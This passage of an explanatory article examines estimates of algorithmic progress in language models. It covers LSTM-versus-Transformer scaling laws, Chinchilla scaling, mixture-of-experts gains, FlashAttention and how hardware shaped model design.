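| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

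None of these changes alone doubles efficiency, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also built an "early" Transformer with the activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and training schedule of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the early one, but they measured only 1.33 times. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain.

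They attribute this to a poor fit between parts of different ages. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. The components of a network are also tuned to each other, much as a training recipe tuned for one image classifier can limit another's performance.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from comparing curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9, so the four later changes may together save almost as much as the product of their individual savings.

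### The gap widens

For the main experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20 million. They trained all the models on the same web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, and the largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The table gives the fitted scaling laws and the extra compute they imply is needed to halve the excess loss.

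| Network | A | Exponent α | Extra compute to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

The modern Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The Transformer's advantage is about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017.

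The compute-equivalent gain follows from the two power laws. Suppose the excess loss of the old method is A × C^(−a) and that of the new one is B × C^(−b). To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs a budget C′ for which

B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a), so C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b).

Dividing C by C′ gives the gain:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, 1 − a/b is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so a hundredfold larger LSTM budget multiplies the gain by about 3.6. The gain grows by roughly this factor between losses of 5.3 and 4.4, because the LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach 4.4.

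In this formula, C is the old method's budget, as in Christiano's first match. His second match starts from the new method's budget, T, so the same equation gives a gain proportional to T^(b/a − 1). This exponent is about 0.33 for the early Transformer and 0.39 for the modern one.

We can estimate both matches for language models from the fitted curves. Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with that budget using about a twentieth as much compute. To match an early Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, close to a frontier budget in 2023, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first estimate is close to the experiments' compute range, but the second extrapolates at least five orders of magnitude beyond it.

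### Dividing compute between the model and the data

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

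In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly threefold when the compute budget grows tenfold. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it. Later researchers traced the earlier recommendation to the small models in Kaplan's experiments, a parameter count that left out those representing the vocabulary, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

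Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction is worth, without training anything. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is right:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They put Kaplan's choice of N and D for a given budget into this formula, and then worked out how little compute would give the same loss with the best choice. Their result gives these gains.

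| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule and the formula both give about 250 million parameters and 7 billion tokens, so switching from the rule to the formula saves no compute. At 10²³, Kaplan's rule gives 220 billion parameters and only 75 billion tokens, while the formula gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The gain from switching first falls and then rises with compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises steadily as a power of compute. At very large budgets, the gain from switching grows roughly as the square root of compute, which is faster than the Transformer's gain.

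Kaplan's rule is tied fairly directly to the computers of its time. It works well at the compute budgets of the experiments behind it and badly at those that followed. A better rule would have been almost no use to someone training with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors to estimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. At 2023 compute budgets, an early Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Switching to Chinchilla scaling multiplies efficiency by 3.7. The remaining improvements multiply it by about 2.6, with a factor of 1.3 from later changes to the Transformer and 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total gain, calculated from unrounded figures, is a factor of about 3,360.

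The first two factors multiply to 1,300, the early Transformer's advantage estimated above from the fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues trained that network with plenty of data, so its measured curve already includes the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, and they separate the two factors afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the two account for 88% of the total.

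An efficiency gain of 3,360 over 11 years means the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 11 months. This gain is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports for the same period. The first version of the study reported a total gain of 6,930, and Gundlach and colleagues' abstract in the ICML conference programme still has that figure. As the loss fell from 5.3 to 4.4, the Transformer's gain rose from 6.3 to 26 in the first version and from 7.9 to 29 in the revised one. The revised curves start slightly further apart and separate slightly more slowly, which contributed to a much lower total.

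Forethought used the first version to compare growing compute budgets with a fixed one. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency at the frontier rose 21,400-fold relative to an LSTM. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP it rose only 155-fold, so the halving time was longer, at about 13 months instead of about 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Someone who already had a Transformer in 2017 and whose compute budget never grew would have seen little progress after that.

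The total leaves out gains from better training data, which are hard to measure because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. The benefit can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped at small compute budgets, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

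### One series of models, two rates of progress

Suppose a laboratory trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but a larger budget each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the laboratory's efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at twofold.

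The 63% comes entirely from the growth of compute. Frontier budgets have grown about 4.2-fold a year, and raising 4.2 to the powers of 0.33 and 0.39 gives annual growth of 60% to 75%. Against a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, the rate is close to zero around 10¹⁹ FLOP and rises as the budget moves away from the range where the rule worked.

All these rates are correct, but they compare the same models with different references. The 63% measures how quickly a developer who still uses LSTMs is falling behind in compute efficiency. It doesn't predict how much better next year's methods will be than this year's, because a rate measured against a fixed old method can stay high long after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

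### How much depends on the LSTM's exponent

The extrapolation is very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. The LSTM's excess loss is 3.36 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the early Transformer's is 0.83 at 10²² FLOP, lower by a factor of 4.1. To reduce its own excess loss by that factor, the LSTM needs 4.1^(1/a) times as much compute, where a is its exponent. The table shows how the result changes if a is higher or lower by a quarter of the gap between 0.067 and 0.093.

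| LSTM exponent | Extra compute needed, starting from 10¹⁶ FLOP | Early Transformer's gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0735 | 200 million times | 200 |
| 0.0670 | 1.3 billion times | 1,300 |
| 0.0605 | 12 billion times | 12,000 |

When Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap by 25% in this way, their total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they change the exponent without holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range matters less because the changed curves no longer fit the measured losses.

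The statistical error of the LSTM's exponent is about 0.001, far less than 25% of the gap. The bigger risk is that the LSTMs could have been tuned better. Gundlach and colleagues began with settings that researchers recommended in 2017, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. When they turned dropout off, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the Transformer's advantage at a loss of 5.3. Leaving dropout on, which suited the small datasets of the time, could therefore have doubled the apparent gain on a logarithmic scale.

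Gundlach and colleagues chose a learning rate for each size of network, but other settings could still favour the Transformer. It trained on sequences of 128 tokens, while the LSTM's gradients were carried back only 32. They acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap. They cite SGD as a precedent. Researchers long thought it was far worse than Adam for training Transformers, until others found that small batches and different settings removed most of the difference.

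The main result uses only single-layer LSTMs, whereas its Transformers get deeper as they grow. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a single layer seems right for small networks. But Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found that LSTMs work best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. By that rule, an LSTM large enough to compete at frontier budgets should have many layers, so extrapolating from single-layer networks may underestimate how well it would perform.

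Droppo and Elibol also provide the best independent test of the gap. They trained LSTMs and Transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next fractions of a second of speech. The scaling exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, with the same irreducible loss for both. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the Transformer's steeper curve would eventually put it ahead.

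Their exponents differ in the same direction but by less, so the gain grows as C^0.15, compared with C^0.25 for the LSTM and early Transformer on text. If the ratio from speech also held for text, the early Transformer's gain at 10²² FLOP would fall from 1,300 to about 120, and the total from 3,360 to about 300. Speech is a different task, so these figures aren't corrections, but the gap could clearly be smaller than the lowest one in the 25% test.

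The LSTM's basic design may be less of a handicap than these curves imply. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern redesign of the LSTM achieves a lower loss than Transformers for the same training compute. This doesn't reduce the gain over the LSTMs of 2012, since the redesign is a new algorithm, but it suggests that networks with a running memory could have improved much more if most researchers hadn't switched to Transformers.

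### Do new designs usually change the exponent?

Most evidence before Gundlach and colleagues' study suggested that changing the algorithm doesn't change the scaling exponent. They cite Hestness and colleagues (2017), who found the same exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent network, and for two rules for updating parameters. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several kinds of Transformer, including hybrids that were partly LSTMs. Theorists have mostly explained the exponent by properties of the data, which don't change when the network does.

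These findings conflict with the new result less than they seem to. They concern how loss falls with more data, not with more compute, and neither compares a pure LSTM with a pure Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also found that most changes barely affect the exponent. It was almost the same for Adam and SGD, and close for the early and modern Transformers (0.089 and 0.093). Kaplan and colleagues found that varying a Transformer's ratio of width to depth 40-fold only slightly affected its loss.

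A difference of only 0.004 makes the gain grow as C^0.04, which multiplies it by about 1.6 over five orders of magnitude of compute. That factor is larger than the 1.33 gain Gundlach and colleagues measured for these changes at small scale, so the changes, which they treat as independent of scale, may be worth about twice as much at the frontier.

### Mixtures of experts

The twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models looks too low for large compute budgets. These models replace some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A model with 64 experts that uses four at a time has far more parameters than a dense model but does about as much arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any mixture-of-experts models but took a constant factor of two from earlier comparisons, some of which did not use the best model size for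 each compute budget.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain from mixture-of-experts models over dense ones rises as a power of compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

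*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates much larger gains, a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40 beyond 10²⁵. Like Tian, it finds that the gain grows with compute. Tian's figure is more reliable for large models because it comes with a direct comparison at that scale, whereas the upper end of Krajewski's is a long extrapolation.

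In 2022, Clark and colleagues had found the opposite, with the advantage shrinking as models grew and eventually disappearing. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to Clark's team training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. This gave the larger models too little data, and mixture-of-experts models need longer training before they pull ahead. An experiment that increases model size but not the amount of data can therefore give the wrong answer even about whether an advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

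The gain disappears at the bottom of the range. In more than 2,000 training runs, *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found that mixture-of-experts models with 10 or 20 million active parameters consistently failed to beat dense ones. From 50 million upwards, even badly configured mixture-of-experts models often won. Li and colleagues then trained the 10- and 20-million-parameter models on 20 and 5 times as much data, respectively. This brought their compute close to that of the 50-million-parameter models, and the results became similar too. The threshold therefore seems to depend on compute and not just on model size.

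Those failures occurred at about the sizes Gundlach and colleagues used in their other experiments. If they had tested mixtures of experts the way they tested the Transformer's components, they might have concluded that the idea was useless.

Some papers do not find a change in slope. *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (2024) reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models scale similarly, though mixture-of-experts models use data about 16% more efficiently at a fixed budget. The theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. Still, the direct test at large scale makes a constant factor of two hard to defend for the best current designs.

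Forethought concludes that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale. Replacing their factor of two with seven would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800. Gundlach and colleagues reply in the revised version that the better ways of scaling experts came after the period they studied. That is a fair defence of their total for 2023, but it also means their constant factor should not be applied to later years.

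### Scaling better and fitting the hardware

A gain that grows with compute doesn't by itself show that an algorithm suits modern machines. Gundlach and colleagues measured compute by counting operations, and a training run of 10¹⁷ operations reaches the same loss on a slow chip as on a fast one. The Transformer's advantage in their experiments therefore comes from the mathematics of the two methods. If the curves are right, the advantage would have been about twentyfold at AlexNet's budget, so people could have used it in 2012. By contrast, MapleSat19 lost to a SAT solver eleven years older when both ran on a Pentium III.

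The benefit of mixture-of-experts models depends on the kind of machine as well as the amount of compute. These models save arithmetic, but the computer has to store every expert, including the ones it isn't using. At two bytes per parameter, Tian and colleagues' model takes up 35 GB, nearly three times as much as the dense model it matched. By comparison, AlexNet's GPUs had 3 GB each. Li and colleagues advise developers to add as many experts as their memory allows, so the best design and the resulting gain depend on how much memory developers can afford.

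The Transformer also has a hardware advantage that a count of operations leaves out. During training, it can process all the tokens in a passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time.

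## Transformers and the design of accelerators

On a GPU, an LSTM and a Transformer train at very different speeds, even when they do the same amount of arithmetic.

### Training on every position at once

An LSTM calculates its gates partly from its own output for the previous token, so it can't start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth. This is true even in training, when the whole text is available from the start. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network can prepare the inputs for all tokens together, but has to calculate its internal states one by one, then go back through them one by one to work out the corrections. A Transformer can process all the tokens at once in training, because each layer needs only the previous layer's results. It loses this advantage when it writes new text, which it has to do token by token.

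Parallel training was one of the main arguments for the Transformer from the start. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani and colleagues (2017) noted that a recurrent layer needs a number of consecutive steps proportional to the length n of the text, while an attention layer needs a constant number. Attention needs about n²d operations, where d is the width of the network, and a recurrent layer needs about nd², so attention takes fewer when n is smaller than d. With a width of 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but 16 times as many for a text of 8,192 tokens. Hardware also influenced how the Transformer compares tokens. Two common methods have similar operation counts, and Vaswani and colleagues chose the one that can use highly optimised matrix multiplication.

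The smaller Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. It translated English into German better than GNMT, Google's LSTM-based system, with a seventh of the reported training FLOP. But the Transformer's figure equals its training time multiplied by eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations a second each, so it seems to have been calculated from machine time. If the GNMT figure was calculated the same way, the factor of seven already includes some of the benefit of running in parallel.

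An invented example shows how large that benefit can be. An H100 GPU can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but its main memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so to run at full speed the GPU has to do about 295 operations on every byte it fetches. Suppose an LSTM and a Transformer need the same number of operations, and each trains on 16 passages of 1,024 tokens at a time. For each two-byte weight it fetches, the LSTM's recurrent part does one multiplication and one addition per passage, or 16 operations per byte. That limits it to 54 trillion operations a second, about 5% of the GPU's peak. The Transformer can use each weight for all 16,384 tokens, so memory bandwidth doesn't limit its speed.

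Suppose a Transformer and an LSTM use the same number of FLOP, and half of the LSTM's are in its recurrent part. If the Transformer runs at full speed and finishes in one hour, the LSTM takes 9.7 hours, with 9.2 spent on the recurrent half and 0.5 on the rest. Training on more passages at once would narrow the gap, but Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, report that even 16 passages per GPU is rarely feasible for large models. The example assumes that the weights are too big for the GPU's fast on-chip memory, which isn't true of small networks.

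### FlashAttention

Early Transformer programs also fell far short of full speed, and attention was a major reason. The network calculates its attention weights from a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. A standard program writes the full table to main memory, reads it back to calculate the weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads them again to average the tokens' contents. For 64 passages of 1,024 tokens and 16 sets of scores per layer, each table has about 1.07 billion entries and takes 2.1 GB at two bytes per entry.

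FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gets the same result without storing these tables. It divides the calculation into blocks, or tiles, that fit in on-chip memory. On an A100, this memory is about ten times as fast as main memory but has only 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processing units.

Tiling is difficult because each weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens, and the program can't compute that sum until it has processed every block. It therefore keeps running totals of the exponentials and of the contents weighted by them. Suppose four tokens have values of e^score of 1, 3, 4 and 2, and contents of 10, 20, 5 and 30. After the first two tokens, the sum of the exponentials is 4 and the weighted total is 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70. After the other two, the sum is 10 and the weighted total is 150. The average is 150/10 = 15, the same as the full table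 would give. The real program also subtracts the largest score so far to keep the exponentials from becoming too large, and rescales its totals when it finds a larger one.

Backpropagation needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention stores the output and the totals instead of the weights, which it recalculates block by block. This takes extra arithmetic but greatly reduces memory traffic. Dao and colleagues measured both programs on an A100, using the attention layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model.

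| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more operations than standard attention but runs 5.7 times as fast. Earlier methods approximated attention with far fewer operations, but many of them didn't save any time.

The amount of memory traffic FlashAttention saves depends on the size of the chip's on-chip memory. For long texts, traffic is roughly proportional to N² in the standard program and to N²d²/M in FlashAttention, where N is the length of the text, d is the number of values per token in each set of scores, and M is the size of the on-chip memory. With d at 64 and M at about 100 KB, FlashAttention's traffic is many times smaller, but most of this advantage would disappear on a chip with very little on-chip memory.

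The gain is smaller over a whole training run, and it depends on the length of the text. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100 GPUs. With passages of about 2,000 tokens, replacing standard attention with FlashAttention-2 raised the speed from 149 to 205 trillion operations a second per GPU. With 8,000 tokens, the speed rose from 80 to 225 trillion. At the 8,000-token speeds, a training run of 10²¹ FLOP on the same eight GPUs would take 18 days with standard attention and 6.4 days with FlashAttention-2.

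No FLOP-based measure of progress records this gain. The network makes the same predictions after the same training, so its loss at a given compute budget doesn't change. Dao calculated FLOP with the usual formula, which leaves out the recalculated weights, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1. Counting every operation would make it slightly less than 1, and one of the field's most widely used improvements would be measured as a slight decline. A researcher who instead estimated compute from GPU hours, and assumed that all programs use the same share of peak performance, would find most of the gain.

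### A new version for each generation of chips

FlashAttention also shows how closely a program can depend on one generation of hardware. The table gives the best speeds reported for attention alone.

| Program | GPU | Trillion operations a second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 | 335 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | 75% |
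| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak speed, but the old attention program sped up by much less when moved to it. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) made attention 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the H100 by using the chip's new ability to move data, multiply matrices and do other calculations at the same time. This overlap helps because GPUs have specialised units for multiplying matrices, which have sped up more than the rest of the chip. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. In a typical layer, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. FlashAttention-3 calculates the exponentials for one block while it multiplies matrices for another.

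The imbalance is greater on the next generation, Blackwell. The B200's matrix units are more than twice as fast as the H100's, but its units for exponentials are no faster. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, therefore redesigned the program again. It approximates 10–25% of the exponentials with a short polynomial, which ordinary arithmetic units can calculate, and skips most of the rescaling of running totals. The approximation adds hardly any error beyond that of rounding to 16 bits. Zadouri and colleagues note that the later B300 can calculate twice as many exponentials per clock cycle, so the approximation may be less useful on that chip.

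A full cross-era test of these programs is impossible because the newer ones use instructions that older chips lack. Older programs can also fail on newer chips. Blackwell doesn't support the H100's matrix instructions, so *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) had to replace FlashAttention-3's basic operations with Blackwell versions for a simulated comparison on a B200. Even chips of the same generation can need different programs. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention programs for Blackwell gaming cards can't make full use of Blackwell data-centre chips, which have an extra kind of on-chip memory.

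The gains from rewriting code for a chip may shrink once the chip has been out for a while. According to the *FlashAttention-4* announcement, NVIDIA has built many of FlashAttention-4's techniques into its own library, which now runs at a similar speed. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the B200, with a 1.5% slowdown in one of the four kinds of test.

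### Numbers with fewer bits

Chip designers have also adapted to neural networks. Scientific programs often need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but neural networks tolerate much coarser rounding. NVIDIA's chips have gone from 16-bit formats to 8-bit (FP8) on the H100 and 4-bit (FP4) on Blackwell. Shah and colleagues describe such reductions in precision as a proven way to get two or four times the speed from the same power and chip area.

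An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so programmers have to choose a scale for each small group of numbers, because a scale that fits large values can round small ones to zero. The speed-up from 8-bit arithmetic therefore needs both the new chip and a new method. FLOP counts don't reflect this speed-up, since an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

Models built for these formats lose some of their advantage on older machines. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a recent model, which stores most of its weights in FP4, on an older AMD chip without FP4 matrix units. The program has to unpack the weights as it runs, one of several extra steps that limit its speed.

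### A model designed around its chips

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed account of fitting a model to particular hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with export rules. The links between GPUs in the same server carry 400 GB a second instead of the H100's 900, and the paper explains how this affected the design.

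DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In the arrangement that Zhao and colleagues describe, 256 experts are spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and the router picks eight experts for each token. The links between servers are about four times slower than those inside a server. If the eight experts were in eight different servers, the token would cross the slower links eight times, so DeepSeek limits the router to experts in at most four servers. The token then crosses the slower links at most four times, and the faster links carry it to the experts within each server.

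Like AlexNet's split across two GPUs, this rule has nothing to do with the task. NVIDIA's newer GB200 system connects 72 GPUs with fast links, so all 64 GPUs would fit inside it and the rule would have little purpose. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the H800's network limits the model to about 67 tokens a second for each user, while a GB200 system could reach 1,200. Both figures are upper limits under ideal conditions, but the 18-fold difference comes almost entirely from the network.

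The slow links also ruled out a common way of splitting each layer's matrices across GPUs during training. DeepSeek instead wrote a schedule that sends data for one part of the work while the GPUs compute another. Even so, up to 20 of each GPU's processing units handled communication instead of arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model trained in FP8. In trials on smaller models, FP8 training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. But the H800's matrix units round too coarsely when adding long lists of FP8 products. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the workaround, which moves the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 products.

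DeepSeek also tested a logarithmic number format for sending data between GPUs. At 8 bits it was more accurate than FP8, but DeepSeek dropped it because GPUs were too slow at logarithms and exponentials, and converting the numbers could add 50–100% overhead to communication. This is a documented case of the selection that Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Zhao and colleagues also ask chip makers for more precise addition and for built-in support for scaling small groups of numbers, which Blackwell already has.

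### Recurrent networks rebuilt for GPUs

If the LSTM lost mainly because it is poorly suited to GPUs, a recurrent network redesigned for GPUs should be able to compete. Researchers have tried several such redesigns.

The most common way to run a recurrent network in parallel is to make each update linear, so that the new memory value is a × old value + b, where a and b depend only on the current token. Two such steps can be merged into one. For example, doubling a number and adding 3, then multiplying by 5 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 10 and adding 16. A GPU can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, works this way. An LSTM's steps can't be merged like this because its gates depend on its previous output.

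Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, helped design the xLSTM, which includes a layer with linear updates and a much larger memory. In the 672 training runs of *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, networks built from these layers outperformed Transformers at every compute budget, partly because their memory updates take less arithmetic than attention, which leaves more compute for the rest of the network.

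The comparison probably favors the xLSTM somewhat. Both networks used a training recipe developed for the xLSTM, and recipes tuned for one image classifier can put another at a disadvantage. Most passages were 8,192 tokens long, a length at which attention requires a lot of compute, and the Transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design. The comparison also matches the networks on FLOP rather than training time. Still, it is strong evidence that a recurrent network can use compute as effectively as a standard Transformer.

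Even counted in FLOP, which don't depend on the hardware, the original LSTM needed 8 to 29 times the Transformer's compute in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues argue that its main weakness is its small memory. It has a single list of numbers, while newer recurrent networks have a table. But hardware is part of the reason the memory is small. Doubling the length of the list quadruples the number of recurrent weights, which soon become too large for a processing unit's on-chip memory. So some of the LSTM's disadvantage at equal FLOP may exist because the hardware made its memory impractical to enlarge.

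In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) kept the LSTM's non-linear updates but changed how the computer calculates them. Their program guesses the network's state at every token, checks how far the guesses are from satisfying the update rule, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of correction were enough. This takes more arithmetic than going through the text once but is up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program. They used it to train LSTMs with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size. But to make the corrections practical to compute, they simplified the LSTM so that its memory values no longer influence one another directly, which Mishra and colleagues say substantially reduces what it can compute.

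The ability to train in parallel can limit a network on tasks that seem to need one step after another, such as following a long series of swaps among several objects. Theory suggests that a Transformer of fixed depth can't do the harder ones on texts of arbitrary length unless it writes out intermediate steps. Mishra and colleagues trained networks on a simple task of this kind, using sequences of 128 steps, and tested them on sequences of up to 512. Two non-linear recurrent networks were at least 99.5% accurate at every length, while a popular linear one failed to learn the task.

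Results at equal training time are much rarer than results at equal FLOP. The closest result comes from the same study, which takes models that combine attention with linear recurrent layers and replaces one or more of the linear layers with non-linear ones. The non-linear layers store their memory in a table sized to suit the GPU's matrix units, but they still have to process the text step by step. Replacing just one linear layer improved accuracy about as much as replacing them all, and slowed training by less than 6%.

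## Rates of progress fitted to many language models

Most published rates of progress for language models come from results that many laboratories have already published, not from controlled experiments. Researchers use statistics to separate the effect of newer methods from the effect of bigger budgets. This lets them include models that nobody else could afford to retrain. But hardly anyone trains a 2014 design with a 2023 budget, or a 2023 design with a 2014 budget, so the data contain almost no examples of two of the four combinations in a cross-era test.

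### Effective compute

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' losses on three standard collections of text and fitted the equation

loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the date in years. Without the two exponentials, this is Hoffmann's formula minus the irreducible loss, which their data could not pin down.

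The exponentials represent better methods. One year of progress multiplies the second term by e^(−b), as would training on e^(b/β) times as much data. A model's effective data is therefore its real data multiplied by e^(bt/β), and its effective parameter count is its real count multiplied by e^(at/α). Effective compute is proportional to the product of the two, so at a constant real budget it grows at a rate of a/α + b/β.

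The fitted values are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. They give a growth rate of 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year, so effective compute doubles about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to random resamples of the models and got a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median rate, the compute needed for a given loss falls 2.7-fold each year.

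Ho and colleagues also extrapolated to a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later authors usually date it to 2012–2023. That gain implies a doubling time of 7.5 months, slightly shorter than 8.4 months, which would give 7,400-fold over the same nine years. The ends of the interval would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), also by Ho, gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year on updated data.

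### Where scale gets into the estimate

Training budgets in this period doubled about every six months, so a model from 2022 usually had both newer methods and far more compute than one from 2016. If a model's date had exactly determined its budget, no fit could have separated the effect of time from the effect of compute. The estimate therefore depends on models that depart from the trend, such as small models from late years. Ho and colleagues list the correlation between date and compute among their limitations.

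Investment in compute may also cause algorithmic progress, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model it in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. If they are right, even perfectly separating the contributions of compute and algorithms statistically would not show how fast algorithms would have improved had compute budgets stayed the same.

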